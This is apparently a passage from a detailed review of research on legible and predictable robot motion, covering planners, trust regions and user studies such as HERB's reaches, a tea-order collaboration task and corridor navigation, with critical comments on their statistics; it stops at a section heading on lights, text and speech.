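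In the abstract of the 2013 paper, Dragan and Srinivasa write that users' confidence in the robot's intent "significantly decreases" outside the trust region, but that finding comes from the follow-up, not from the larger experiment. The follow-up tested nothing between 40 and 320, so confidence could have started to fall anywhere in that range. How much the fall matters depends on the task. A partner who needs to make only one early guess may do well with a very wide swing, while someone who keeps watching may begin to doubt their first guess.

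Another robot can't simply adopt a β of 40 either. The squared-speed cost of a movement quadruples if the movement doubles in size and takes the same time, so the number has meaning only for a particular scene and scale. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning β from the person who will watch the robot, or setting it according to how ambiguous the scene is, as measured by the legibility of the predictable path. They also suspect that a human arm would need a tighter limit than a robot's, because people lose confidence when another person moves even slightly oddly.

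### Arms with many joints

The procedure works the same way for a robot arm as for a dot on a screen, but each waypoint specifies the arm's joint angles, often seven of them, instead of two coordinates. The difficulty is computing V_G, which must be known at every waypoint for every candidate goal.

If the cost is squared speed and there are no obstacles, a short formula gives V_G immediately. Dragan and Srinivasa used it to plan legible reaches for a seven-jointed arm in real time, and after 40 repetitions the hand's path bulged outwards much like the dot's. They advise caution about this result because the formula assumes that people expect each joint to move directly to its final angle, which nobody had tested. On an arm built very differently from a human one, moving every joint directly could take the hand along a path nobody would expect.

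With obstacles, there is usually no formula for V_G, so the planner must find the lowest-cost movement from a waypoint to a goal. For a path with 50 waypoints and two goals, it would have to solve 100 such problems per improvement step, or 4,000 for 40 steps. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that a rough answer may be enough, because V_G matters only through its effect on legibility. An error that changes the cost of every goal by the same amount cancels out when the model compares them. A planner might therefore consider only the hand and ignore the elbow, for example, although this fails if the elbow's movement is needed to tell the goals apart.

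Later planners avoid some of this work by scoring movements differently. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes a planner that maps each trajectory into a simplified, hand-designed space in which distances show how strongly a position suggests each goal. The planner can then add up distances to the true goal, which takes much less computation than planning complete movements to every possible goal. However, *SLOT-V* warns that a hand-designed model of human expectations may be too simple for complex environments, and proposes learning the model instead.

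In *A flexible optimization-based method for synthesizing intent-expressive robot arm motion*, Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2018) also optimised a whole trajectory, but used a new measure of how well it expresses intent. They designed their planner for several types of arm, and it treats the task's requirements as constraints. In experiments with real and simulated robots, people worked better with its movements than with those of other methods, including the best available at the time.

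Other researchers changed how the planner searches for a trajectory rather than how it scores one. Yammanuru and colleagues use STOMP, a planner that tries random variations of a trajectory and moves towards those that score well. STOMP doesn't need a gradient, which helps when the score has no convenient formula, but it still has to evaluate every variation. *Through the Clutter* (2025) uses potential fields, in which the goal attracts the hand and other objects repel it. The planner scales these forces using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that also defines how cluttered the table is. Following a force from moment to moment takes far less computation than optimising a complete path, but the robot can get stuck where the forces balance.

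Robots that move among people have to replan as the people move, so they often plan only the next stretch. *Legibot* (2024) considers a service robot that carries something to one person while others stand nearby. The robot's planner penalises short paths that resemble the way to somebody else, and it avoids obstacles that may be moving. Yammanuru and colleagues describe a similar approach for robots that must show whether they will pass a person on the left or the right. At each time step, their planner builds a new path from a set of simple movements. Planning in short stretches keeps the computation manageable, but the robot may overlook a signal whose benefit comes only later in the movement.

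More recent planners learn from examples, and *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a general shift away from hand-designed cost functions. Some use diffusion models, which generate a trajectory by gradually removing noise from a random one. This moves much of the computation into training, but someone still has to decide how far to exaggerate. According to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), an earlier diffusion planner called Legibility Diffuser doesn't account for how ambiguous the scene is and relies on hand-tuned weights.

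## Do people read legible motion sooner, and does it help them work with a robot?

A planner that raises the legibility score is useful only if people recognise the movement's goal sooner. The trust-region studies found that people do when they watch a dot move across a screen. A robot's arm is harder to read, because its elbow, wrist and fingers move as well as its hand, and someone working beside a robot can't give it their full attention. Other experiments have used videos of a real arm, a robot in the same room, or a task that a person and a robot did together.

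### Two reaches by a dot, a robot and a person

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for the earliest of these tests, which they first published with Lee in 2013. Participants saw a dot, the robot HERB or a person reach for one of two objects that stood close together. For each of the three, the researchers designed one reach that scored higher for predictability and one that scored higher for legibility. Because the researchers designed the reaches, the experiment tested whether people agree with the scores and did not test whether the planner works.

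The researchers tried to vary only the path of the hand. HERB kept the same timing, elbow position and finger movements in both of its reaches, and its wrist turned the way human wrists do. The researchers cropped the person's head out of the video so that viewers could not follow the eyes, and they slowed all the videos to limit the effect of timing.

Separate groups judged predictability and legibility. The predictability group saw the character before it moved and drew the path they expected it to take to its goal. They then watched both reaches and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched what they had imagined. The legibility group watched only one reach and stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. The researchers scored these answers as they did in the larger trust-region study.

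Legible reaches scored 6.75 on average and predictable reaches 5.73 (F(1,241) = 5.62, p = .019). Guessing at a random moment would average 2.5, so both kinds of reach gave people useful information. The difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The type of reach accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores (η² = .02). One likely reason is that HERB's two reaches were similar, with legibility scores only 0.04 apart. The larger trust-region study compared paths of very different widths and found an effect about ten times as large.

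Scoring wrong answers as zero also treats people who guessed wrong as if they would never have learned the goal, although anyone can see it once the hand arrives. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore analysed the answers again, assuming that each person's chance of being right started at one half and reached certainty by the end. On this measure, the legible reach scored higher at every moment. Its advantage looked weaker for the human character, whose viewers were usually right but answered late. That difference may be due to chance, because the main analysis found no significant difference between the characters.

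Predictable reaches matched people's expectations better than legible ones, by 0.8 points on the seven-point scale (F(1,310) = 21.88, p < .001). This effect was also small (η² = .02), and it depended on the character, though it was clear for the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa also count it as confirmed for the human, but the p-value they print is 0.28, which is not significant and may be a misprint for 0.028. For HERB, people thought the legible reach matched their expectations at least as well as the predictable one.

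### What people expected of HERB

The drawings help explain the exception. For the dot and the human, people expected a roughly straight line. For HERB, some drew straight lines and others drew paths that looked more like the legible reach.

Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five people with no technical background how they expected HERB to move, and their answers differed. One thought HERB's large hand would knock over the other object unless it came in from the right. A second also expected it to come from the right, because a robot would be more careful than a person. A third thought HERB was too stiff to reach straight and would move one joint at a time, so its hand would follow two straight segments. The fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth expected it to push against the other object for support.

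Five interviews are too few to show how common each expectation is, but they do show that a designer can't assume observers will expect a straight reach, which is the assumption built into the cost function. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that a robot would have to adapt to the individual observer to be predictable.

HERB's legible reach worked even though the cost function behind it was wrong for many people, possibly because legibility doesn't require as accurate a cost function as predictability does. The observer only has to find the movement stranger as a reach for one bottle than as a reach for the other. The two people who expected HERB to come in from the right would still take a hand far to the right as a sign that it was reaching for the right-hand bottle.

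### Studies that favour straight movement

In *Towards Legible Robot Navigation* (2013), Lichtenthäler and Kirsch reviewed 18 articles, added their own experiments with mobile robots, and named straight movement towards the goal as the main factor in legible navigation. They acknowledge that this is contrary to what Dragan and her colleagues found for arms, where curved motion was more legible.

In one of Lichtenthäler and Kirsch's experiments, people watched simulated videos of a robot and a person whose paths crossed in an office. The navigation software sometimes made the robot swerve, spin round or run into the person, and viewers rated these movements as not legible. In another experiment, participants steered a real robot while someone walked across its path. The researchers concluded from the way participants steered that a robot should drive straight for its goal and stop only when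 it would otherwise get in the person's way.

These swerves were side effects of software for avoiding a person and weren't designed to reveal a goal. The results show that aimless swerving confuses people, but aimless swerving is different from swinging away from a rival goal. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch's definition of legibility also already excluded surprising movements. They suggest that an arm moving with nobody in its way may differ from a robot whose path a person might cross. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* has since compared legible and non-legible navigation in hallways.

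A year later, Lichtenthäler and Kirsch looked for the conflict between the two properties in similar videos (*Goal-Predictability vs. Trajectory-Predictability*, 2014). Sixteen people watched 12 clips of a robot and a person crossing paths. Partway through each clip, they said which of three tables the robot was heading for and how it would change direction next. Correct answers to the two questions had a weak positive correlation (.16, p < .05), so the two properties did not conflict.

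However, the second question does not measure predictability in Dragan and Srinivasa's sense, because participants guessed the robot's next turn without knowing its goal. Someone who has worked out the goal can better guess the turn, so the answers to the two questions would tend to agree even when the clearest path is not the expected one. The four navigation methods in the clips differed mainly in how they reacted to the person, and none was designed to exaggerate the robot's motion.

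In this pilot study, people who correctly predicted the robot's next direction tended to rate it as safer, more comfortable and more reliable, with correlations between .23 and .28. Correctly predicting its goal was not linked to these ratings. Someone about to cross a robot's path may care more about where it will be in the next second than which table it will reach.

Zhao and colleagues tested curved reaches more directly. Thirty people sat facing a Baxter robot and a row of 15 coloured cups, ten of which were targets. While the arm moved, they turned a pointer towards the cup they thought it was reaching for. The robot made five kinds of reach, each lasting eight seconds, and everyone saw each kind of reach to each target three times.

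On average, a straight reach with a pointing hand did best, and a curved reach with a pointing hand came second. Zhao and colleagues had not expected this and suggest that a curve is more likely to confuse people when there are many targets. But they do not list the difference between the two motions as significant. The evidence for pointing is stronger, because people took significantly longer to find the cup when the hand followed the same straight path but pointed at the table.

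The reach that changed the arm's joint angles least was the hardest to read early on. By that measure it was the most efficient of the five, but people watching the hand do not seem to judge efficiency that way. They improved more on this reach than on any other over the 150 trials, although it never became as easy to read as the better ones.

*Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2016) compared several existing methods in a series of experiments. Both the design of the arm and the measure of success affected how well each method did, so the best kind of motion may depend on the robot and on what is measured. For example, a method can help people guess the robot's intent earlier than other methods do but make the task take longer.

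Legibility methods are difficult to compare because experiments differ. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) proposes testing all the methods against a set of movements independent of any one method. Researchers could then use the same human responses to evaluate every method, instead of running a new experiment for each.

### How people signal a reach to each other

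The exaggeration in legible robot motion comes from a formula, so people may or may not exaggerate a reach when they want someone to understand it. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) had 14 people reach for one of two bottles that stood five centimetres apart. In one condition, the experimenter across the table pretended to work on his laptop. In the other, he watched, and the participants tried to show which bottle they were reaching for through movement alone.

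When they tried to communicate, people slowed down, taking 750 milliseconds on average instead of 650. They also opened their hands fully after 59% of the reach instead of 71%, although none of them reported doing so. Many changed their grip, for instance by taking the further bottle from above. Few exaggerated the path by the 15 centimetres or so that the researchers would have needed to notice it on video. In an earlier experiment with more precise measurements, Sartori and her colleagues had found deviations of at most 1.6 centimetres. Two people in the pilot phase swung their hands much as a legible planner would, but they already knew the research.

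Kebüde and colleagues then built the four cues (slower movement, earlier hand opening, a different grip and an exaggerated path) into the reaches of a simulated robot. Thirty people watched 96 videos covering every combination of cues and stopped each video when they were sure of the target. Their score was the fraction of the video they needed, or 1 if they guessed wrong, so lower is better.

| Cues in the robot's reach | Average score |
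|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Slower movement | 0.50 |
| Earlier hand opening | 0.51 |
| Different grip | 0.52 |
| Exaggerated path | 0.63 |
| Exaggerated path and different grip | 0.49 |
| All four | 0.44 |

Exaggeration alone made people's guesses worse (p < .0001). It did no harm when combined with a different grip, and the reach with all four cues had the best score. The apparent benefit of slower movement needs some caution, because someone who takes just as long to decide will have used a smaller fraction of a longer video.

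Kebüde and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the result on exaggeration. Viewers saw the scene from a single camera position that gave a poor sense of depth, and the hand swung only sideways, away from the other object. The researchers also copied the robot's path from one participant's movements, whereas a legible planner would calculate the swing for the scene, so the study did not test such a planner. It shows that moving the hand away from the wrong object is not always enough, and that a planner may need to account for where the observer is sitting.

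### Filling tea orders with a robot

An early guess helps a person only if they can act on it. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested this with a café task in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015). A two-armed robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant collected the tea ingredients for that cup from bins of the same colour. The participant had to know which cup the robot was reaching for before choosing the ingredients, but the robot never had to react to the participant.

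Each round had four orders. Participants knew that the robot would take the two front cups first and then the two back ones, so they had to infer its goal only for the first and third orders. The front cups stood far apart, which made the first order easy. The back cups stood closer together and further from the robot, which made the third order ambiguous. The main results come from the third order.

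Eighteen people aged 18 to 61 each did three full rounds, one with functional motion, one with predictable motion and one with legible motion, and the researchers varied which kind came first. All the movements took the same amount of time, so any advantage had to come from the shape of the path.

The researchers measured coordination time, which ran from the robot's first movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for its ingredients. On the ambiguous order, it was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 participants were quicker. Coordination took longest with functional motion (p < .0001 against predictable motion). On the easy first order, coordination time did not differ between legible and predictable motion, which fits the theory.

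Total task time ended when the last ingredient touched the tray. Participants finished significantly sooner with predictable than with functional motion (p < .0001), but the further gain from legible motion was not significant (p = .27). Video recordings suggest this was because some people who picked the right cup early then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check, losing part of the time they had saved.

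Even so, 15 of the 18 participants were faster overall with legible motion than with predictable motion. If the two were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. The published test may have been too weak to detect the difference. Its degrees of freedom (2 and 51) suggest that it treated the 54 measurements as if they came from 54 different people, when in fact 18 people each tried all three motions. A real saving in total time is therefore more likely than the p-value of .27 suggests, but the count of faster participants does not show how large it was.

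The third measure was concurrent motion, the time when the person and the robot were both moving. The researchers had expected people to keep back while the functional arm twisted. Most participants worked alongside it, although some leaned back or took a curved route to the tray. The robot took longer over its part than participants did, so concurrent motion equalled the time they spent collecting ingredients and added nothing to the comparison. Because the robot was slower, an order usually had to wait for the cup, however early the person had finished.

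Some design choices affect what the comparison can show. Because the functional planner's paths vary, the researchers generated a small set and kept the one with the lowest legibility score, in order to study the misleading paths that such a planner sometimes produces by accident. Their result therefore shows how much harm a bad path can do, and an average one would probably do less. The robot moved predictably in the practice round, which taught participants to expect that style, but legible motion still shortened coordination time. The cups came in the same order in all three test rounds, and one participant who noticed this identified the cup almost at once in his functional round.

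Twelve of the 18 participants preferred legible motion. It also scored higher than predictable motion on a combined measure of which program people liked most and found fastest and easiest (p < .01). But it did not score significantly higher on separate ratings of fluency, trust or the robot's capability, and people felt equally safe with both. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible motion improved people's sense of safety, comfort and trust, so these effects may depend on the robot and the task.

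Functional motion received the lowest ratings, although a couple of participants rated it the most intelligent of the three programs. Its path came from random sampling, but some people thought the robot was searching among the cups or playing with them, and one said it had tricked them.

### Why people called the legible motion predictable

Participants tended to rate the legible reach as both clearer and closer to what they would have expected. Dragan and colleagues had thought the predictable reach would score higher on the second measure. Some participants described the legible reach as direct or efficient. Others described the predictable reach as inefficient, or wrongly said that it had started towards the other cup.

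The researchers think that participants rationalised the motion. Legible motion made their task easier, which led them to believe that it was what they would have expected all along. A misunderstanding of the word "predictable" is not an obvious explanation, because the questionnaire included items such as whether the reach matched what people would have expected given the cup the robot was reaching for.

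As evidence, they report that ratings of legibility and predictability were strongly correlated (r = .91). But this figure covers all three kinds of motion, and people rated the functional reaches low on both. That alone would produce a high correlation, even if participants had clearly distinguished between the other two. The higher ratings for the legible reach are better evidence of rationalisation, but the researchers describe them only as a tendency.

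They tested the explanation in an online follow-up with 16 people. Participants saw a movement from the practice round and thought about how they expected the robot to move in the ambiguous scene. They then watched the predictable and legible reaches and chose the one that better matched their expectation. They did not have to work out which cup the robot was reaching for. Participants chose the predictable reach about 70% of the time, which the researchers report as significantly more than half (p = .0251).

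That p-value fits 22 choices out of 32, so each of the 16 people probably chose twice. If each had chosen once and 11 had picked the predictable reach, a one-sided test would give about .1. Two choices by the same person are likely to agree, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The follow-up also changed more than the need to infer the goal, because it used a video instead of a robot in the room. Rationalisation is a reasonable explanation of the ratings, but it needs a larger test.

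If the rationalisation explanation is right, a questionnaire after a joint task is a poor way to find out what people expected beforehand, and the unpredictability of a wide reach would bother people less when the reach is helping them. Rationalisation can't explain the HERB result in the video study, though, because those participants drew the path they expected before they saw the robot move. Many drew something other than a straight line.

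### When the robot also reads the person

In *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues studied a task in which both the person and the robot had to infer a goal, unlike the tea task, where only the person did. A participant picked up a cup from the left or right side of a table, and the robot took one from the other side. The robot then chose one of two bins to empty its cup into, and the participant had to use the same bin.

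The experiment combined two versions of each skill. In the simpler version of intent recognition, the robot detected which side the person had chosen only once a cup had left the table. In the better version, it tracked a blue glove on the person's hand and could detect the choice before they grasped the cup. The robot then carried its own cup towards the bin along either a straight path or a legible one. Eighteen university students tried all four combinations.

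With legible motion, people gave higher ratings for the team's fluency, the robot's contribution and capability, and the clarity of its intention. They also started moving towards the right bin somewhat earlier, but this difference was only marginally significant (p < .09), and the time from then until they poured did not differ significantly. The better intent recognition did not significantly improve performance on its own.

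The measures may have missed some of the benefit, because people were not always trying to be fast. Chang and colleagues noticed that many participants tried to pour at the same moment as the robot. The researchers used the moment a participant's cup started moving as the time they inferred the robot's intent, so someone who already knew it but waited for the robot would have seemed slow to work it out.

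The time both partners spent moving at once depended on how the two skills were combined (F(1,17) = 9.74, p < .01). It was lowest when the robot had neither the better recognition nor legible motion, and highest when it had just one of the two. Chang and colleagues suggest that people found it easier to synchronise with a robot that was either quick throughout or slow throughout. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, but it is a reason not to assume that the benefits of two helpful features will always add up.

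At the end, 14 of the 18 participants said that one program had performed significantly better than the others. Seven chose the version with both skills, four chose legible motion with the simpler recognition, two chose better recognition with straight motion, and one chose the version with neither. Chang and colleagues claim in their introduction that a team performs better overall when the robot both recognises and communicates intent. Their data support this claim if performance means people's impression of the robot, but they do not show that the team worked faster.

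### The price of the detour

*Legible Shared Autonomy* shows the drawbacks of legible motion more clearly. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot while the robot infers their goal and helps them reach it. The robot's motion has to show the person which goal it has inferred, so that they know when they can let it do the rest.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports that legible motion reduced people's control effort by 27% in a test with a physical robot, compared with 47% in an earlier simulation. However, the task took 12% longer, with the average time rising from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. The robot sometimes moved away from the direct path at first to make its goal clear. The tea-order study could not have shown this delay, because the researchers made every movement last equally long.

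Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. Someone who steers a robot all day may accept an extra second per reach if it means less work at the controls. On a production line where the robot is slower than the person, that second would delay every item.

No one appears to have directly replicated the 2013 video study or the tea-order study, and the shared-autonomy study tests a different use of legible motion. The scenes were also simpler than most real ones. Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues point out that researchers have tested legible motion mainly in uncluttered spaces, though people and robots usually work together in cluttered ones.

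The evidence is good enough to say that when a robot reaches for one of two objects that are close together, a suitable detour lets most people identify the goal sooner. It does not justify making every reach wide. The detour did not help in the tea task when the objects were far apart, and among many cups a straight reach with a pointing hand did at least as well. None of these experiments has shown convincingly that legible motion helps a person and a robot finish their shared task sooner.

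## Which part of its intent should a robot show, and by what means?

Someone sitting across a table from a robot needs to know which object it is reaching for. In a narrow corridor, people can usually see which end a robot is heading for, but they need to know whether it will pass on the left or the right. If neither the person nor the robot makes this clear, both may move to the same side, and then both to the other. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini et al., 2021) traces this "reciprocal dance" to robots that fail to predict how people will move. It also describes robots that stop because they allow for so many ways people might move that they can't find a safe path.

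In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis compared a robot that shows its destination with one that shows which side it will pass on. Participants in the tea-order study only had to work out what the robot intended, but a pedestrian in a corridor also affects what the robot should do next.

### Five ways to meet someone in a corridor

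The researchers built a corridor 5.8 metres long and 2 metres wide from room dividers. Forty-five people from a university played factory inspectors, walking from one end to the other to put stickers on an easel. Each time they set off, a wheeled robot started towards them from the opposite end. Everyone did five trials of six crossings, each trial with a different controller, in an order that varied between participants.

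All five controllers used the same planner. Twenty times a second, it simulated 250 three-second movements and scored them for progress and safety. It assumed the person would keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction. Four controllers added a reward for revealing some intent.

The destination controller treated the two ends of the corridor as candidate goals and rewarded movements that made the robot's actual destination more probable under the goal-inference formula. The fixed-side controller used two invented goals, one to the left of the destination and one to the right. It received one at random and steered towards it whatever the person did. The adaptive-side controller used the same invented goals, but it also applied the formula to the person's movement and chose the side the person seemed less likely to take.

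The fourth controller was Social Momentum, which Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper introduced in 2018. It needs no invented goals because it uses the combined angular momentum of the robot and the person. Seen from above, an imaginary line between two walkers turns anticlockwise if they pass each other on the right and clockwise if they pass on the left. The sign of the angular momentum gives the passing side, and the size of the angular momentum grows as their lines of travel move further apart. The controller rewards movements that increase whichever rotation has already begun, so if the person drifts slightly to one side, the robot exaggerates its own drift to the other. The fifth controller had no reward for showing intent and only avoided collisions.

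A robot in a corridor shows its destination by moving predictably. Both ends lie on the corridor's long axis, so a straight path towards one already rules out the other, and the robot has nothing to exaggerate. In the experiment, the reward kept the robot on a narrow path to the end of the corridor. The result can therefore show only that it is unhelpful to stress a goal everybody already knows, not that a robot should hide its destination in a lobby with several exits, where people may not know which one it is heading for.

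### What changed when the robot showed a side

The table gives the averages for each controller. Participants rated competence and discomfort on nine-point scales after each trial. The last two columns come from the recorded movements.

| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
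| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

Participants rated Social Momentum and the adaptive-side controller as significantly more competent than the other three controllers. Discomfort was significantly lower with the adaptive-side controller than with the fixed-side or destination controller. The fixed-side controller scored no higher for competence than the one that gave no signal, and some participants complained that the fixed-side robot did not adapt to the way they walked.

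The researchers also measured people's average acceleration, which rises when a walker has to speed up, slow down or swerve. Acceleration was significantly lower with each of the three controllers that showed a side than with the destination controller or no signal, so people walked more smoothly even when the robot chose its side at random and stuck to it.

Participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly between controllers, which makes these results harder to interpret. The wording of the questions may partly explain the lack of a significant difference, because participants knew in every trial which end of the corridor the robot was heading for. The study did not directly measure whether they recognised earlier which side the robot would pass on.

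After finding no difference in these ratings, Goyal and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in an exploratory analysis. At each moment, they calculated how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted the conflict as resolved once this predicted distance rose above 0.8 metres and stayed there. The conflict-resolution time is the time from that moment until the two were closest, so a larger number means an earlier resolution.

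The differences are large. At the speeds in the experiment, 1.63 seconds corresponds to more than two metres along the corridor, and 0.28 seconds to about 40 centimetres. With no signal, the robot and the person had typically almost met before it was clear that they would pass comfortably. Social Momentum resolved conflicts significantly earlier than every other controller, and the two controllers that used invented side goals resolved them significantly earlier than the destination controller or no signal. The order stayed the same when the researchers changed the threshold to 0.6 metres or 1 metre.

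Goyal and colleagues interpret a longer time as a sign that people understood the robot's passing side earlier. But the predicted distance depends on both walkers, so it would also rise if the robot moved aside early and the person took no notice. The last column of the table helps a little to separate these explanations. It shows each walker's share of the avoidance, measured by how much that walker's changes of speed and direction reduced the conflict. People contributed at least three quarters of the avoidance with every controller, so the robot's swerve alone is unlikely to explain the earlier resolution. They may have moved early because they had inferred the robot's intent, or because they saw a gap and walked into it.

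### Clarity or courtesy?

When a robot moves aside, the motion is both considerate and clear, and people might like it for either reason. Pedestrians also have customs about which side to take. In this corridor, 69% of encounters ended in a pass on the same side, far more than chance would produce. A controller might have done well just because it followed the custom.

The fixed-side controller chose its side at random, so it went against the custom about half the time. People still walked more smoothly and resolved conflicts earlier with it than with the destination controller or no signal. Those two conditions left the choice of side to the person, and the custom was followed most often in them, in 81% and 76% of encounters respectively. Following the custom therefore doesn't explain why showing a side helped.

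Consideration for the person is harder to rule out as an explanation. The adaptive side and Social Momentum both respond to the person's movement, so each makes it clearer which side the robot will take while also giving way to the person's preference. Only the fixed side signals without giving way. It matched the adaptive side in timing but not in ratings of competence or comfort, which suggests that early signalling made the encounters smoother and that adapting to the person improved the ratings. A direct test would need a robot that gives way just as much but does so late or ambiguously, and the experiment had no such controller.

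There are other reasons for caution about the study. Each controller was tuned separately, and one of the researchers had helped to develop Social Momentum. Five of the 12 planned measures showed no significant effect. The robot travelled at 0.33 metres per second, less than a third of walking speed, so people had longer to react than they would with a faster robot.

### People who are not paying attention

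The second experiment used the same corridor and task with 45 new participants, who listened to a recorded passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone while they walked. Each participant met the robot in the Social Momentum, adaptive-side and no-signal conditions. The researchers compared these participants with the undistracted ones from the first experiment.

The distraction roughly doubled ratings of mental demand and reduced average walking speed from 1.11 to 0.96 metres per second. Goyal and colleagues had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but they found no evidence of this on any measure.

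They still found coordination benefits. Conflict-resolution times were 2.35 seconds with Social Momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive side and 0.81 with no signal, and all three differed significantly. People also accelerated significantly less with Social Momentum than with no signal, but their ratings did not differ between the controllers. Distracted people gave more uniform ratings, perhaps because they noticed only that the robot was safe enough. The researchers suggest that people may respond to movement at the edge of their attention without consciously interpreting it.

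The times also cast doubt on whether the measure mainly records how soon people understood the robot. If it did, distraction should have shortened the times. Instead, they were more than 40% longer than in the first experiment for all three controllers, so distracted people appear to have resolved conflicts earlier than attentive ones. Slower walking would explain an increase of only about 10%. The comparison between controllers within each experiment is still sound, but it is better evidence of smooth passing than of early understanding.

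### Showing what the robot thinks its user wants

A robot in shared autonomy has no goal of its own to show, only its guess about the user's. The method in *Legible Shared Autonomy* scores each possible movement of the robot by how well it separates the goal the robot has inferred from the goal most easily confused with it:

Legibility of an action = log P(action | inferred goal) − log [highest P(action | any other goal)]

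Each probability is how likely a user would be to make that movement if they wanted a particular object. A score of zero means the movement fits two objects equally well. The robot multiplies this score by a weight and adds it to a score for getting closer to the inferred goal. Because the robot considers only its next movement instead of a complete path, it can recalculate fast enough to keep up with a user who changes direction.

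The robot also starts to take more control once the probability of its best guess exceeds 0.6, and takes still more as it approaches the object. While that probability is low, the user's commands carry more weight. If the user lets go of the controls, the robot takes over completely.

The researchers first tested the method in a simulation in which 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring objects. Halfway through, the program paused and participants reported whether the robot had understood them and which object it had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they said it had understood them in 38% of trials and named the inferred object correctly in 54%, little better than a guess. Both figures were 96% with a moderate weight on legibility and 99% with twice that weight.

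Doubling the weight also made the movement seem more intuitive, raising the average rating from 6.7 to 8.4 out of 10. But people's ratings of how well they had collaborated with the robot stayed at about 7, and some found the stronger version too assertive. A robot that shows its guess very clearly may make its user feel that the decision has already been made.

The researchers expected legible assistance to help users notice the robot's wrong guesses sooner and relax after right ones. They did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. They acknowledge that the user might then see the mistake more easily but find it harder to correct, because the robot also has more control when it is confident.

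### Showing priorities

An observer can know a robot's goal without knowing how the robot will balance speed against caution. A passenger in a self-driving car may know that it is about to change lanes and still be alarmed when it brakes hard to merge behind another vehicle. Someone who knew that the car prioritized safety far above speed would have expected the hard braking.

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, tried to teach people a robot's priorities through examples. They described a simulated car's objective as a weighted sum of features such as its distance from other cars, its acceleration and its progress. The car always drove in the best way for its own objective, without exaggeration, and the program chose which situations to show. A lane change on an empty road looks much the same whatever the car's priorities are, but a lane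 change with another car alongside reveals them.

The program needed a model of how people learn from examples. A perfect reasoner would discard any objective under which the observed drive was not exactly the best one, and could identify the car's objective from a single example. People can't judge a drive that precisely. Of the other models the researchers tried, the best one assumed that people discard an objective only if it would have produced a visibly different path.

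After watching the examples, participants saw new traffic situations and chose which of four drives matched the car's style. Those taught with the best alternative did significantly better than those whose examples were chosen as if they were perfect reasoners (p = .025). This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had picked the best of several alternatives before the comparison. The best alternative did not do significantly better than a set of eight random situations (p = .23).

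The reason was that people who saw the car speed up and merge in front of another vehicle, but never saw it slow down and merge behind one, tended to conclude that it always merged in front. They did worse on such tests than if they had seen no merging. Once Huang and colleagues made the program include an example of every strategy, it taught people better than random examples did, though the difference was barely significant (p = .049). The number of examples people saw made almost no difference. A robot that demonstrates only its most striking behaviour could therefore leave people with a worse idea of its priorities than if it had shown them nothing.

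### Showing what the robot cannot do

When a robot fails at a task, an observer who wants to help needs to know what it was trying to do and why it could not. If the robot grasps a heavy cup and stops, neither is very clear. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, developed a way for the robot to mime the rest of the task.

The robot's hand stays where the task failed, while its elbow, shoulder and base imitate the movement the hand would have made. When a robot can't lift a cup, for example, its hand stays on the cup and its elbow rises. The planner scores the movement of each body part as follows:

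Score = |v| × |w| × (cos θ)^k

Here v is the movement of the body part, w is the movement the hand would have made, and θ is the angle between them. A large movement scores well because people notice it, and the power k penalises movement in the wrong direction. With k = 3, which the researchers used for all their test videos, a movement 60 degrees off course gets an eighth of the score it would get in the right direction.

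The researchers also tried having the robot's joints, or its elbow and shoulder, move as they would in a successful attempt. These more faithful versions were confusing because the elbow moved down when the robot was supposed to be lifting, and the robot swung left when it was supposed to be pushing a shelf away. As with the wide reach for a bottle, the movement that conveyed the task differed from the movement needed to do it.

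In the main study, 120 people watched videos of one of five tasks. Half saw the mimed attempt, and half saw the robot repeat the failed action three times. The correct goal was ranked first out of four by 95% of those who saw the mimed attempt, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated failure. The gain was largest for pushing tasks and smaller for the cup, because the reach had already made that goal fairly clear.

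People found the cause of the failure harder to identify. The correct explanation ranked second out of five on average with the mimed attempt and third with repeated failure. One of the other explanations was that the robot was too weak, which looks the same as the cup being too heavy. The method also works only when something stops the hand from moving further, so it can't show that the robot doesn't see an object or doesn't know how to grasp it. For those failures, a few words would probably be clearer than any movement.

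### Motion compared with lights, text and speech

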